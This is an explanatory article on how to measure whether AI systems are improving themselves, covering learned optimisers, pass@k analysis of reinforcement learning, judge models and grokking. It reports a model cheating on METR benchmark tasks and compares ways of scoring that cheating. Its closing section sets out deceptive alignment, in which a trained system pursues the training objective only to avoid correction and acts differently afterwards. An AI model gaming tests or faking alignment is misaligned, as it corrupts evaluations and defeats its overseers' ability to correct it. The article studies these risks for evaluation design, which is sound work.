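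Some of the progress since VeLO came from reducing what the learned part does. Celo2 has the user set the step size and uses a calculation from Muon. A tester can measure how much the learned part contributes by replacing it with a simple formula, keeping everything else the same and comparing the results.

The best way to deal with a hidden range is to test every version at several distances from its training tasks and report the results separately. Suppose two versions of an optimiser have these speeds relative to tuned Adam, where 1 means equally fast:

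| Parameters in the network | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The average rises by about 40 per cent, but nearly all of the gain comes from the smallest networks. Both versions are slower than Adam on the largest network.

### Optimisers that train their successors

A limited range is a particular problem when a learned optimiser trains other optimisers. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) used a learned optimiser to train new ones from scratch. In the 2021 experiment, the ten optimisers started with random parameters and trained one another.

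At first the optimisers learned slowly or diverged, meaning that the loss grew out of control. As some of them became better at optimising, training sped up, which Metz and colleagues describe as a positive feedback loop. After ten days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores, the process had produced optimisers that beat Adam even when Adam's step size was tuned for each task.

The experiment shows a system speeding up its own training, but it gives little evidence of how far such a loop can go. The optimisers began with random parameters, so they had a lot of room to speed up early on. The team also measured the optimisers' progress on the kinds of tasks they were trained on.

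When the developers of VeLO, a learned optimiser, used it to train a new optimiser with the same architecture, the loss fell at first and then diverged. VeLO did train an older kind of learned optimiser, which kept improving over three days. The VeLO team concluded in 2022 that self-improving optimisers were not yet feasible, because training an optimiser was too different from the tasks VeLO had been trained on.

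Tests of such a loop should therefore include training the next optimiser among the held-out tasks. Without it, scores on ordinary tasks could rise every round until the loop suddenly fails.

### Old abilities that look new

A language model may be able to solve a problem long before it solves it reliably. Training can then raise its score sharply without adding many problems to those it can solve. To detect this, testers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

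pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60 per cent, pass@1 rises by 59 points, but pass@256 can rise by only 8.

In practice, p is unknown. A tester who draws n answers and finds c of them correct can estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With one correct answer out of ten, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 0.5.

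Training can even raise pass@1 while it lowers pass@k for large k. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of ten problems 5 per cent of the time. After training, it always solves six of them and never solves the other four:

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 8 | 34% | 60% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 32 | 81% | 60% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 60% |

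Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models gave. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did extend what a model could solve.

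One possible objection is that the models reached some correct answers by luck. Answers in the AIME mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 23 per cent chance of finding the right one within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that the models had solved. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but the researchers saw the same pattern in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing.

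In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a small model for longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model did better across a wide range of values of k and solved some tasks on which the base model failed at every attempt. The gains depended on how long training lasted and how well the base model already did on the task.

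Failure at every attempt does not prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem 0.1 per cent of the time has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on the number of attempts. The two studies also used different tasks and lengths of training, so each may be right about its own setting.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning tends to stay within a model's reach. In a common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets the learning signal

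(reward − average reward of the group) / spread of the rewards

If one attempt out of eight is correct, it gets a signal of about 2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and every signal is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problems furthest beyond it.

Cai and colleagues tested five models on three mathematics benchmarks, two of which were AIME problems from different years. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. That drop is too small to mean much, because a single AIME problem moves a model's average by about 1.1 points if the three benchmarks count equally.

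They then tried a method with three rounds. Each round starts by finding the limit of what the model can solve in 256 attempts. A stronger teacher then supplies worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and reinforcement learning follows. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. Because the teacher supplied new solutions, the result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation. It does not show that reinforcement learning alone can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

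The evidence so far suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, and that longer or more varied training may sometimes add new ones. Greater reliability is still growth in capability when a model gets only one attempt, which matters because many users can't check 256 answers. But if training adds no new solutions, this growth is limited, because pass@1 cannot rise above the base model's pass@k at large k.

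A tester should therefore report the whole pass@k curve for each version, up to a stated number of attempts, and check the reasoning behind rare successes. If the system writes its own practice questions, the tester must also check for the diversity illusion, in which newly worded questions require the same old skills.

### Scores that the system can influence

A system that optimises against a measure may find ways to raise its score without doing the task. In METR's June 2026 results, the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

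The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress. Only the lowest figure is below METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

Even the direction of change can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose an old model passes 55 out of 100 tasks without cheating. A new model passes 50, fails 30 and cheats on 20:

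| How the tester scores cheating | New model's score | Change from the old model |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 50% | −5 points |
| Leave those tasks out | 62.5% | +7.5 points |
| As success | 70% | +15 points |

None of these rules is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the tasks where the model cheated changes the test, especially if those are mostly hard ones. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model finds flaws in the test.

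The best remedy is to fix the flaw and rerun the affected tasks. Otherwise, the tester should publish all three figures and apply the same rules to older models. If only some of the figures show a rise in the score, the test is inconclusive. The tester should also keep the system from accessing the final scoring program during training.

A learned optimiser can also produce a misleading curve without cheating. VeLO's training rewarded a low loss at the last step, not low losses along the way, and VeLO receives the fraction of the run completed as an input. During a run, the loss can level off or rise, and it often drops sharply just before the planned end. A tester who fitted a curve to the first 80 per cent of such a run could mistake a temporary plateau for a lasting one. Running the optimiser for several planned lengths and comparing only the final losses avoids this error.

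### Judges with the same limits as the system

If a language model judges whether another model's artifacts are new, a limit in the judge can look like a plateau in the system. A judge trained on the same data as the system may rate an artifact as predictable even though it would surprise most people. If the system produces ideas the judge can't interpret, the judge may mistake them for noise or for familiar ideas. In either case, measured novelty levels off even if the system is still producing things that matter to people.

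Testers can check a judge by mixing in artifacts they already know to be new or repeated, at several levels of difficulty. Suppose a judge marks 18 out of 100 artifacts as new early in a run and 8 out of 100 later. In the checks, it recognises 90 per cent of new artifacts at the early level of difficulty but only 40 per cent at the later level, and it never marks a repeat as new. The corrected counts are 18/0.9 and 8/0.4, which are both 20, so the whole decline came from the judge.

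Good items for the check include work published after the judge's training cutoff. A second judge from an unrelated model family also helps, but two models trained largely on the same internet text may share blind spots. The tester may need human specialists for the most difficult artifacts.

An outside judge can cause the opposite error if the tester counts the judge's work as part of the system's progress. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules. Testing EURISKO together with its user would have given a very different result from testing the program alone. If a judge's feedback reaches the system during a run, the tester should either treat the judge as part of the system or repeat the run without the feedback.

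### Complexity that parameter counts miss

The number of parameters in a network usually stays the same throughout training, so it can't show whether the network's behaviour is becoming more complex. VeLO's parameter count didn't change during its training, but it learned to start with small steps, enlarge them and shrink them again towards the end of a run, without anyone programming such a schedule. It also used step sizes that differed by up to a factor of a million between parts of the same network.

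Measuring the complexity of what a network has learned can also mislead, because the network may find a simpler solution as it improves. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a small network that learned to add numbers and take the remainder after division by 113. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones, and only much later began to answer new ones correctly.

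The researchers found that the general method had been developing gradually inside the network before its test score jumped. The network dropped the memorised answers afterwards. It was therefore still making progress for part of the time when its test score was flat.

By a rough calculation, complexity could fall more than a hundredfold in such a case. A full table of answers takes about 87,000 bits, because there are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and each answer takes about 6.8 bits. A program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder needs at most a few hundred bits. A tester who treated falling complexity as decline would therefore be wrong.

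Testers should always report complexity alongside performance on held-out tasks. If complexity falls while performance rises, the system has probably found a more general solution. If both fall, it may be losing abilities. Testers can also measure the structure in the system's outputs, using the same amount of output and the same observer each time.

For small networks, researchers can sometimes identify the internal method and track its progress directly, as Nanda and colleagues did. This requires working out the method first, which is much harder for a large language model.

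### Aims that the score does not reveal

A score measures how well a system does what the tester wants, but a learned optimiser may be pursuing a different goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term mesa-optimiser for a trained system that itself searches for actions or plans that serve an internal objective, called the mesa-objective. The base objective is the score that training maximises.

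Training selects systems by what they do, so it can't distinguish between two aims that lead to the same behaviour. Suppose an agent is trained to leave buildings whose exits are all red. An agent that aims for exits and one that aims for red objects will both score 100 per cent. In a new building with blue exits and a red cupboard, the first agent still leaves and the second goes to the cupboard. If the second agent then becomes much better at planning routes, it reaches the cupboard faster but still scores zero, so the tester sees a plateau while the agent's ability to plan is growing.

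Hubinger and colleagues also describe a more difficult possibility, which they call deceptive alignment. A mesa-optimiser with a different aim might pursue the base objective during training so that training does not change its aim, then behave differently afterwards. Training scores would measure what the system does during training, but not how it would use its abilities elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues presented this in 2019 as a theoretical risk and did not demonstrate it in an experiment.

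VeLO gives researchers a reason to be careful before blaming a failure on a hidden aim. It receives the planned number of steps at the start of a run. Its developers tested four ways of continuing a run past that number on 620 tasks. Letting VeLO carry on unchanged gave the worst result in 52 per cent of the experiments, while increasing the planned number to the new total gave the best result in 49 per cent. VeLO's parameters were the same in both cases, so part of the failure came from the information it received.

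A tester can therefore change the information, the incentives and the setting one at a time to see which change restores performance. The tester can also give an early and a late version the same small amount of extra training on the test task. Suppose both score 10 per cent beforehand, and the extra training raises the early version to 15 per cent and the late one to 55. The late version had gained either an unused ability or a greater ability to learn, which the ordinary score did not show.

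These checks can reveal growth that doesn't show up in a score, but they can't establish a system's objective. Two systems with different objectives may act identically in every test and differ only in a situation nobody thought to include. Researchers may be able to look for the objective inside a small network, but with a large one they can only vary the test situations widely and state which ones the results cover.
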